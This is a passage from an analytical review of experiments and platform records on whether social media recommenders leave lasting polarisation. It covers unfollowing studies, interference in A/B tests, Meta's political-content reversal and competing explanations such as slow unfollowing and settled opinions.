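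The effect of one change in exposure clearly outlasted the experiment. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, used advertisements on X to show people in Nigeria a 42-second video of celebrities discouraging ethnic hatred. The sample was 73,136 users who had previously engaged with hateful posts, and the campaign ran for 20 weeks. Hateful posting fell by 2.5% among everyone assigned to the campaign and by an estimated 5.5% among those the advertisements reached. About three quarters of the effect remained over the four months after the campaign ended.

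This does not fit the idea that effects last only when ties change, since the campaign did not add or remove any follows. But hateful posting is only an indirect sign of affective polarisation. The same users posted 4.6% less overall, and most of that decline persisted too, so part of the lasting effect may come from people using X less.

### Changing whom people follow

Rathje and colleagues, in *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, paid Twitter users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers in two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. If the control group rated the other party at 20 out of 100, for example, the gain would be 4.7 points, about twice the effect of removing hostile posts for a week.

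This is the best evidence that changing ties has lasting effects, but people may have felt warmer after six months either because they still didn't follow the influencers or because the break had permanently changed their feelings. Asking a random half of the participants to follow the influencers again would distinguish between these explanations.

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, added ties instead of removing them. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets and others up to four conservative ones. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered outlets from the other side than among people offered outlets from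 their own. For those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06 standard deviations. Political opinions did not measurably change, whereas on X opinions changed and affective polarisation did not.

Few people unsubscribed in the first two weeks. A single click affected which news sites people visited, and this effect shrank over the first six weeks but was still significant after twelve.

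However, Facebook's algorithm weakened these new ties. In the first two weeks, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them, while people offered outlets from the other side saw 31. Levy attributes more of this gap to the algorithm than to people's reluctance to subscribe, and the filtering increased slightly over time. A tie between camps can therefore survive even when few posts pass through it. On such a platform, returning to a chronological feed would revive neglected ties between the camps and also preserve the partisan ties that the algorithm had encouraged.

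People may be especially likely to neglect ties formed through recommendations. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, in which people accepted friend-of-friend suggestions more often than other kinds but used the resulting ties least.

New ties can also increase polarisation. In the Twitter experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing liberal content, the researchers paid participants to follow bots that reposted political opponents. Levy suggests that opposing opinion leaders may upset people more than opposing news outlets do, and that the payments kept people reading content they would normally avoid.

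Without an intervention, people rarely unfollow anyone. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Over six months, people dropped 0.52% of these follows per month. At that rate, half of them would still exist after eleven years. The earlier equation for follow lists on X used an invented unfollowing rate about four times as high, so real recovery could be much slower than in that example.

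Persuading people to change whom they follow is also difficult. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed advertisements for accurate sources to X users who followed inaccurate ones. The experiment included 28,582 people, and the advertisements did not change whom they followed.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

Deactivating an account removes all exposure and suspends every tie. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for a month in autumn 2018, in an experiment with about 1,700 participants, including the control group. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 2.09 degrees on a feeling thermometer, which was not statistically significant. In a six-week experiment with nearly 20,000 Facebook users before the 2020 election, the effects on affective polarisation were close to zero.

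While people are off the platform, a deactivation experiment cannot separate the effects of ties from those of exposure. Measuring polarisation after they return could be more informative, because their old friends and follows are still there. If ties sustain polarisation, any fall in polarisation during deactivation should reverse as people start reading their feeds again. In the 2018 experiment, though, people continued to use Facebook less after the month of deactivation ended, which would complicate such a test.

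### Do changes in ties last longer?

| Experiment | What changed | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Exposure | During the change | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Exposure | During the change | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Liu and colleagues | Exposure | Short term only | Limited change in policy attitudes |
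| Piccardi and colleagues | Exposure | One day after the end | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Jahani and colleagues | Exposure | Four months after the end | About three quarters of the fall in hateful posting remained |
| Levy | Ties | About two months after the offer | Slightly less affective polarisation |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ties | At least six months | Feelings towards the other party still warmer |

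Both experiments that changed ties had effects months later, as expected. But there is very little evidence that the effects of exposure fade. The Meta experiments found no effect to begin with, Piccardi and colleagues stopped measuring after a day, and most of the effect remained in the one exposure experiment with a long follow-up.

The kind of content each experiment changed explains the results about as well as whether it changed ties or exposure. Piccardi and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues both reduced people's exposure to hostile partisan material and improved their feelings towards the other party, although only Rathje and colleagues changed ties. The Meta experiments changed the order of posts, the political leaning of their sources or the presence of reshares. Much of what they removed or moved was probably harmless, since political content made up only about 7% of what a typical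 Facebook user saw.

A better test would change ties and exposure separately for the same accounts. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide political leaders' posts on X without altering whom participants followed. They were studying misinformation, but the method could work for polarisation. Researchers could hide hyperpartisan influencers' posts from one random group for a month, pay another group to unfollow the same influencers, and survey both groups and a control group six months later. If only the group paid to unfollow still differed from the control group, the change in ties would be the likely reason.

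Even this would test only how ties affect feelings. An experiment like that of Piccardi and colleagues could test the reverse by recording whom participants followed and unfollowed in the months after their feelings changed.

### Why treating a few people cannot reveal a tipping point

Like the X experiment, these trials left the recommender's setting almost unchanged across the network. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, altered the feeds of only about one in 20,000 American Facebook users.

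A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that changing one user's feed shifts their opinion by a, and that people shift by b for every one-point shift in the average opinion of their contacts. If everyone's feed changes, each user first shifts by a, then by another ab because their contacts have shifted, then by ab², and so on. As long as b is below 1, the total is

a + ab + ab² + … = a/(1 − b)

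An experiment on scattered users measures only a. If a is 0.1, changing everyone's feed shifts opinions by 0.2 when b is 0.5, by 1 when b is 0.9 and by 10 when b is 0.99. The formula assumes small shifts and fixed ties, so the larger figures are not realistic predictions, but the total does grow without limit as b approaches 1, the point where the network tips. The same small experimental result could therefore come from a network far from tipping or very close to it.

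Null results have a similar problem. If a were exactly zero, the total would be too, but no experiment can establish an exact zero. Nyhan and colleagues could not have detected an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, yet the total would be 0.1 standard deviations if b were 0.9.

### When the control group changes too

An experiment compares treated people with untreated ones, so its estimate of the effect is wrong if the treatment also affects the untreated people. This is called interference, and it is hard to avoid with link recommendations because a new tie changes the networks of both people it connects.

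Testing a recommender on only one community can give the wrong direction for its effect on segregation, because new ties between communities also change the untreated community. Suppose two communities each have 600 internal ties and 400 ties link them, so 60% of each community's ties are internal. A platform tests friend-of-friend suggestions on one community, whose members form 500 new ties, half of them with the other community. The treated community now has 850 internal ties and 650 cross ties, so its internal share is 57%. The untreated community has gained the same 250 cross ties, which lowers its internal share to 48%. Comparing the two, the suggestions appear to have increased segregation by about nine percentage points. But if both communities had received them, each would have had 850 internal ties and 900 cross ties, and the internal share would have fallen from 60% to 49%.

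Zhang and colleagues also simulated A/B tests of their simulated recommenders, which raised or lowered segregation while they were on. They corrected for interference by ignoring the recommended ties that the control community received and counting the treated community's recommended cross ties twice. In the example above, this correction gives exactly the right answer.

The correction did not remove the bias in the simulations, which let the network keep growing. The corrected tests overestimated the effect of the similarity recommender on segregation and underestimated that of the friend-of-friend recommender. Their estimates of the effect on clustering were accurate for the similarity recommender but far too low for the friend-of-friend recommender. The bias has no consistent direction, so researchers cannot simply subtract it. In most cases the error also grew over time, presumably because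 newcomers formed further ties through the recommended ones. Running a trial for longer, the obvious way to detect slow changes in a network, could therefore make its estimates worse.

Feeds can cause interference as well. Jahani and colleagues examined 400 accounts that were outside their Nigerian experiment but that participants had often reposted. When a larger share of an account's audience was in the treatment group, the account lost more of the people who used to repost its hateful posts. For each additional percentage point, this loss rose by 5.4% among participants and by 4.5% among people outside the experiment. Jahani and colleagues suspect X's ranking algorithm was responsible, because fewer reposts would have made the accounts less visible to everyone.

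They calculate that, at the level of treatment these audiences actually received, hateful reposts fell by about 53%. This figure is extrapolated from small differences between accounts, but it is far larger than the 2.5% reduction in participants' own hateful posts. An intervention may therefore have a small effect on individuals and a large one on what spreads through the network.

### Treating whole communities

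Researchers can reduce interference with graph-cluster randomisation. They divide a network into clusters of people who mostly interact with each other, then assign whole clusters, rather than individuals, to the treatment or control group. Most of a treated person's contacts should then be treated too.

Jahani and colleagues used a version of this design. They grouped 80,154 users by who mentioned whom into 4,253 clusters of about 19 people on average, and assigned each cluster at random. They then reversed each person's assignment with a probability of 18%, so that people in the same position could have different numbers of treated contacts. Comparing such people is a way to estimate b, the influence of contacts in the calculation above.

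They found no such influence among participants, but it would have been hard to detect. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment, and about 78% of the accounts they reposted changed from one month to the next. Most of what could influence a cluster came from outside it. The turnover also suggests that the accounts people pay attention to on X change much faster than the accounts they follow, so a cluster that interacts today may not be a community in a few months.

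Outside researchers can buy advertisements or alter volunteers' feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, for example, describes an experiment in which participants used altered feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks. But only a platform can change the recommender for everyone in a community. Platforms already run some product tests on clusters of users, but as of December 2026 none appears to have published a trial that changed a recommender for whole communities, measured polarisation and then changed the recommender back.

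Such a trial could use countries or language groups with few ties to each other. Some would keep the old recommender, some would switch to the new one for a year and then switch back, and the rest would switch and stay on the new one. If polarisation in the groups that switched back fell to the level in those that never switched, researchers could rule out hysteresis at that setting. If it did not, they would still have to wait long enough to rule out slow recovery. That might take many years if people unfollow accounts as rarely as Ashkinaze and colleagues found.

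Each community would count as a single observation, so the platform would need many of them, and an election in one could obscure the effect of the recommender. The trial might also polarise entire communities, which is an ethical obstacle. A platform could partly avoid this by taking a change it already planned to make and introducing it in different places at different times. If the change proved harmful, the platform could withdraw it in the same staggered way.

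## Platform records and explanations that need no tipping point

Platforms regularly change their recommenders for everybody at once, so each change affects a whole network rather than a scattered sample of users. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists 399 policy announcements that Facebook and its parent company Meta made between 2016 and 2025.

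The public records of ties cover only the introduction of a recommender, and those that include a reversal cover only exposure, so they can't settle whether polarisation outlasts a recommender. If it does, the cause may not be hysteresis. People may be slow to unfollow, the restored recommender may rely on old data, opinions may rarely change, or the polarisation may have come from something other than the recommender.

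### When Twitter began suggesting accounts

Twitter launched Who to Follow, a panel of suggested accounts, on 30 July 2010 and extended it to all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose by about 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the recommender probably caused the increase. Recommenders may account for a larger share of ties now, since Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate of over 50%.

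Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained followers about 50% faster than before, compared with about 15% faster for accounts with fewer than 10,000. Friend-of-friend suggestions show each account roughly in proportion to its follower count, so they add about the same number of percentage points to every account's daily growth rate. But accounts with over a million followers had been growing by 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts grow 50% faster and the small ones 17% faster. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of very popular accounts.

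The network also became slightly more clustered. The share of new follows between accounts that already had a contact in common rose from 72% to 75%. The share of new follows that the other account eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%.

Facebook's People You May Know had a larger effect when it appeared on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, found that the feature nearly doubled new ties per day among Facebook users in New Orleans and raised triangles per new tie by 63%. They cite an earlier analysis in which about 60% of the extra ties joined people who could have connected more than six months before.

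These figures cover only new ties, and the whole network could respond differently to a reversal. If Twitter had removed Who to Follow after a year, the share of new follows that closed a triangle would probably have dropped back towards 72% within weeks, while most of the follows from that year stayed in place. A researcher would then have found recovery in new follows but persistence across all follows. Twitter kept the feature, and Su and colleagues think its long-term effects may be impossible to estimate because so much else on the platform changed.

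Neither study recorded users' politics. Following a celebrity could bring two camps closer together or further apart, depending on who else follows that celebrity.

### Recommended ties on Tumblr

Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, studied how users of Flickr and Tumblr built their contacts, but had data on recommendations only for Tumblr. They counted a follow as recommended if the user made it shortly after seeing the suggestion. The typical recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the typical blog that users found for themselves, and its followers overlapped about four times as much with the user's existing contacts.

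In a matching experiment, Aiello and Barbieri grouped Tumblr users who had joined within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first few blogs in the same order. In each group, some users took their next follow from a recommendation and others chose it themselves. Across about 25,000 groups, the next follows were more varied among users who took recommendations, which suggests that recommendations did not push everyone towards the same few blogs. One possible reason is that Tumblr reshuffled its suggestions at random each time the page loaded.

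*People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on the video platform Kwai in which friend recommendations also made users' personal networks more diverse, as well as larger and denser. These results count against the assumption that link recommendation always narrows a network, but they don't show that it reduces network segregation. For example, ten conservatives who each follow a different conservative blog would score as highly varied on the Tumblr measure.

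Aiello and Barbieri also found that the core of a typical user's network forms in the first month of activity and the first 50 to 100 follows. A recommender may therefore have the most influence on people who join while it is running. If the company later reverted it, those people could keep the networks they had built under it, while later arrivals built different ones. The platform would then recover partly through the arrival of new users, as in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues.

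### Reversals on Facebook

Facebook has changed its feed and changed it back at least once. Around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 emergency measures to limit untrustworthy news about the American election. According to University College Dublin, these cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and in March 2021 the feed went back to promoting a higher share of untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for these measures in their report on chronological feeds. For at least part of that experiment, therefore, the algorithmic feed was not Facebook's usual one.

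Meta's reversal on political content spanned a longer period. The company began testing ways to show less of it in February 2021 and applied the policy worldwide by July 2022. In January 2025 it announced that it would phase political content back in with a "more personalized approach", as Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported. The return covers suggested ties as well as the content users see, since Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* lists suggested groups, pages and accounts among the places where political recommendations may appear.

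Talaga and colleagues tracked reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions per post fell by about 78%, while reactions to 21 pages on other subjects, such as sport and restaurants, rose by 78%. Reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post around the end of the policy. That is half the level of April 2020 to March 2021, but the earlier period included a presidential election, and the data stop five weeks after Meta's announcement. Only outlets of low and medium quality saw the increase.

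Exposure can fall this way without anyone unfollowing. The campaign group Accountable Tech asked five political Instagram accounts, with 13.5 million followers between them, to share their figures. Fortune (2024) reported that the average reach of their posts fell by an estimated 65% over ten weeks, but five accounts are far too few to represent the platform.

The most complete record comes from Italy, where *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) followed 281 members of parliament who held seats before and after the 2022 election. The periods in the table come from breaks in the data, not from Meta's announcements.

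| Period | Views per post | Reactions per post | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | 53,368 | 948 | 227 |
| September 2021 to December 2022 | 26,079 | 669 | 140 |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 | 397 | 111 |
| March to November 2025 | 34,918 | 1,200 | 370 |

Views recovered to only 65% of their original level. Giglietto concludes that the effects were not fully reversible and suggests that either the algorithm still limited the reach of political posts or users' behaviour had changed more lastingly.

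The other columns make a lasting loss of interest unlikely. Reactions ended 27% above their original level and comments 63% above theirs. Posts drew about 18 reactions per thousand views in 2021 and about 34 after the reversal. A feed that shows political posts mainly to people who want them would produce this pattern of fewer views and more reactions per view. On this reading, Meta moved to a new setting instead of returning to its old one, so the shortfall in views is not evidence of hysteresis. The figures also mix paid with unpaid views, and the baseline covers only 37 weeks.

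Giglietto found a different kind of persistence among 146 accounts that he classed as extremist. Their views per post fell by 24% between the first and third periods, but they posted 62% more often, so their total weekly views rose by 14%. After the reversal, their posting rate rose further, to 141% above its original level. People who post can adapt to a recommender and keep their new habits after it changes, without a tipping point or any change in who follows whom.

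None of these records covers a network's ties or its users' opinions while the recommender is changed and then changed back, and as of December 2026 no public record appears to. The companies may have such a record, since they routinely run controlled tests of their recommenders, but Pappalardo and colleagues note that outside researchers have little access to the results.

### Slow unfollowing

A tie can outlast the recommender that prompted it simply because nobody removes it. Suppose users drop a third of their recommended ties each year and form no new ones of the same kind. The share left after t years is then

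(2/3)^t

After seven weeks, the length of the X experiment, 95% of the ties remain. After one year 67% remain, and after five years 13%. A seven-week study would therefore find almost no recovery, even though the network has only one resting state. This explanation predicts the X result, in which follow lists hardly changed when users switched the algorithm off.

Real unfollowing may be much slower. The rate that Ashkinaze and colleagues measured would leave 99% of ties intact after seven weeks and 73% after five years. But the follows they tracked were not necessarily recommended, and users may value recommended follows less and drop them sooner.

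The studies of Twitter and Tumblr can't supply a better figure. Su and colleagues used a snapshot of the network from August 2011, which leaves out follows that users had already dropped. Aiello and Barbieri counted every follow a user had ever made, whether or not it lasted.

Slow unfollowing can also look like a second stable state if some ties last much longer than others. Suppose half of the recommended ties are casual, and users drop 60% of these each year. The other half matter more, and users drop only 6% of them each year. In the first year, a third of all the ties disappear, as before. By the fifth year, most of the remaining ties are the ones that matter more, and only about 8% of the remaining ties disappear that year. After five years, 37% of the original ties remain, compared with 13% if a third of the remaining ties disappeared every year. An observer would see a fast recovery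 that seemed to stall, although users would eventually drop every tie.

Mediated ties, which form through earlier recommended ones, would slow recovery further. So would a recommender that kept suggesting the same kinds of account.

### Old data in a restored recommender

A restored recommender still learns from data that users produced in the meantime. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, measured how long old viewing affects new recommendations, using automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories.

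In this experiment, accounts first watched either 30 or 120 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar, the list beside the playing video, within about 30 videos of the switch. This took no longer for accounts with the longer far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly. Its recommendations were neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history delayed the change.

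A heavy user may watch thirty videos in a few days. Someone who watched only the study's minimum of 140 videos in 15 months would need about three months. Either way, YouTube's sidebar adjusts much faster than the simulated recommender of Bellina and colleagues.

Old data alone are therefore unlikely to preserve polarisation on YouTube for years. But the automated accounts changed what they watched while the recommender stayed the same. When a platform reverts its recommender, users may keep watching what they watched before. If they do, they supply new partisan data every day, and how quickly the old data lose their influence hardly matters.

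Another experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggests that such habits matter more than the recommendations. Four accounts each watched 60 videos from a real person's history. One then continued with that person's actual choices, while the other three only followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for people who had watched the most far-right videos. The results were very similar when accounts replaying the histories of the heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to those viewers' three most visited channels, so the subscriptions seem to have made little difference.

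Both experiments compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only histories from desktop computers. They also cover YouTube only after it changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content and harmful misinformation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody outside YouTube could now recreate the earlier version. If the earlier recommender helped form people's 2021 habits, these experiments could not have detected it.

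### Settled opinions

Opinions might also persist because people seldom change their minds, regardless of their ties and feeds. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 attitudes and behaviours that an American survey had asked the same people about three times. If people make lasting changes to their views, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first, whereas if they only waver around settled views, it should resemble both equally. Overall, the answers fitted the second pattern better, and most changes seemed temporary.

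This kind of stability is a weak explanation for persistence. People who drift back to a settled view after other disturbances should also drift back after a recommender shifts their opinions, perhaps even while the recommender is still running. And if opinions were so stable that nothing could shift them, the recommender could not have polarised them.

Settled opinions could preserve a recommender's effect only if the recommender reached people before their opinions settled. This might apply to young people, or to anyone facing a new issue, as the war in Ukraine still was at the time of the X experiment. If such opinions later hardened, they could last without support from ties or exposure. Testing this would require surveying people for years after the feed changed back.

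Feelings towards the other party do not seem to be fixed either, since they improved for months when people unfollowed hyperpartisan influencers.

### Causes outside the recommender

Polarisation would also outlast the recommender if something else had caused it. Comparisons between age groups suggest that social media was not the main cause in the United States. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, found that an index of eight polarisation measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media. If recommenders had been the main cause, the younger group should have polarised faster.

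The comparison does not rule out a smaller or less direct effect. Politicians and journalists may have become more partisan because of what spread on social media, and older people may then have heard them on television. This influence would also persist after the feed changed, until politicians and journalists adjusted.

In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden. Facebook and Twitter were available in all twelve, so their recommenders cannot be enough to produce a rise. They may still have contributed to a rise where other conditions, such as a two-party system, favoured it, or slowed the fall elsewhere.

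People can also find partisan content without relying on any one platform. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite evidence that the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed, because they turned to other sites.

The recommender may have caused only part of the rise in polarisation. Suppose a measure of polarisation rises by 10 points while a new recommender is running, 2 because of the recommender and 8 because of an election and its aftermath. Reverting to the old recommender can remove at most 2 points. If it removes both, someone who attributed the whole rise to the new recommender would conclude that 80% of its effect had persisted, when none of it had. Only a comparison with similar people who never had the new recommender would reveal the mistake.

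*A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, points out that the null results of the 2020 Facebook experiments leave open whether social media created polarisation in the past. An earlier effect could have persisted through hysteresis, or simply because people's opinions had settled.

### How a reset could separate the explanations

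All of these explanations allow polarisation to last for a while after the old recommender returns, so it may take years to tell them apart by observation alone. Resetting ties would be more informative. A company could restore consenting users' follow lists to what they were before the recommender changed.

If slow unfollowing were the only obstacle, a reset would lower network segregation at once, and it would stay low. Under hysteresis, segregation would stay low only if the reset carried the network past the border between its two stable states. After a smaller reset, people whose opinions had moved apart would rebuild their camps. If settled opinions or outside causes kept people apart, they would rebuild their camps after a reset of any size.

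A failed reset would therefore be ambiguous, but a series of resets of different sizes could help distinguish between the explanations. If restoring a tenth or a quarter of the old ties had no lasting effect and restoring half of them reunited the network permanently, that would be strong evidence of two stable states, because none of the other explanations predicts such a threshold.

The predictions in the table assume that each explanation acts alone and that the old recommender stays in place throughout.

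| Explanation | After reverting | After also resetting ties | After a long wait without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | The camps stay | The camps dissolve for good if the reset is large enough, and otherwise re-form | The camps stay |
| Slow unfollowing | Segregation falls very gradually | Segregation falls at once and stays low | The network recovers |
| Old data in the recommender | Recommendations stay partisan until new behaviour outweighs the old record | Users see suggestions for the accounts they have just lost, until the record is out of date | The network recovers if users' habits have changed |
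| Settled opinions | Exposure changes but opinions do not | Segregation falls, then returns as users choose like-minded accounts again | Opinions change mainly as younger people replace older ones |
| Causes outside the recommender | Only the recommender's share, if any, disappears | Segregation falls, then returns while the other causes last | Polarisation rises or falls with the other causes |
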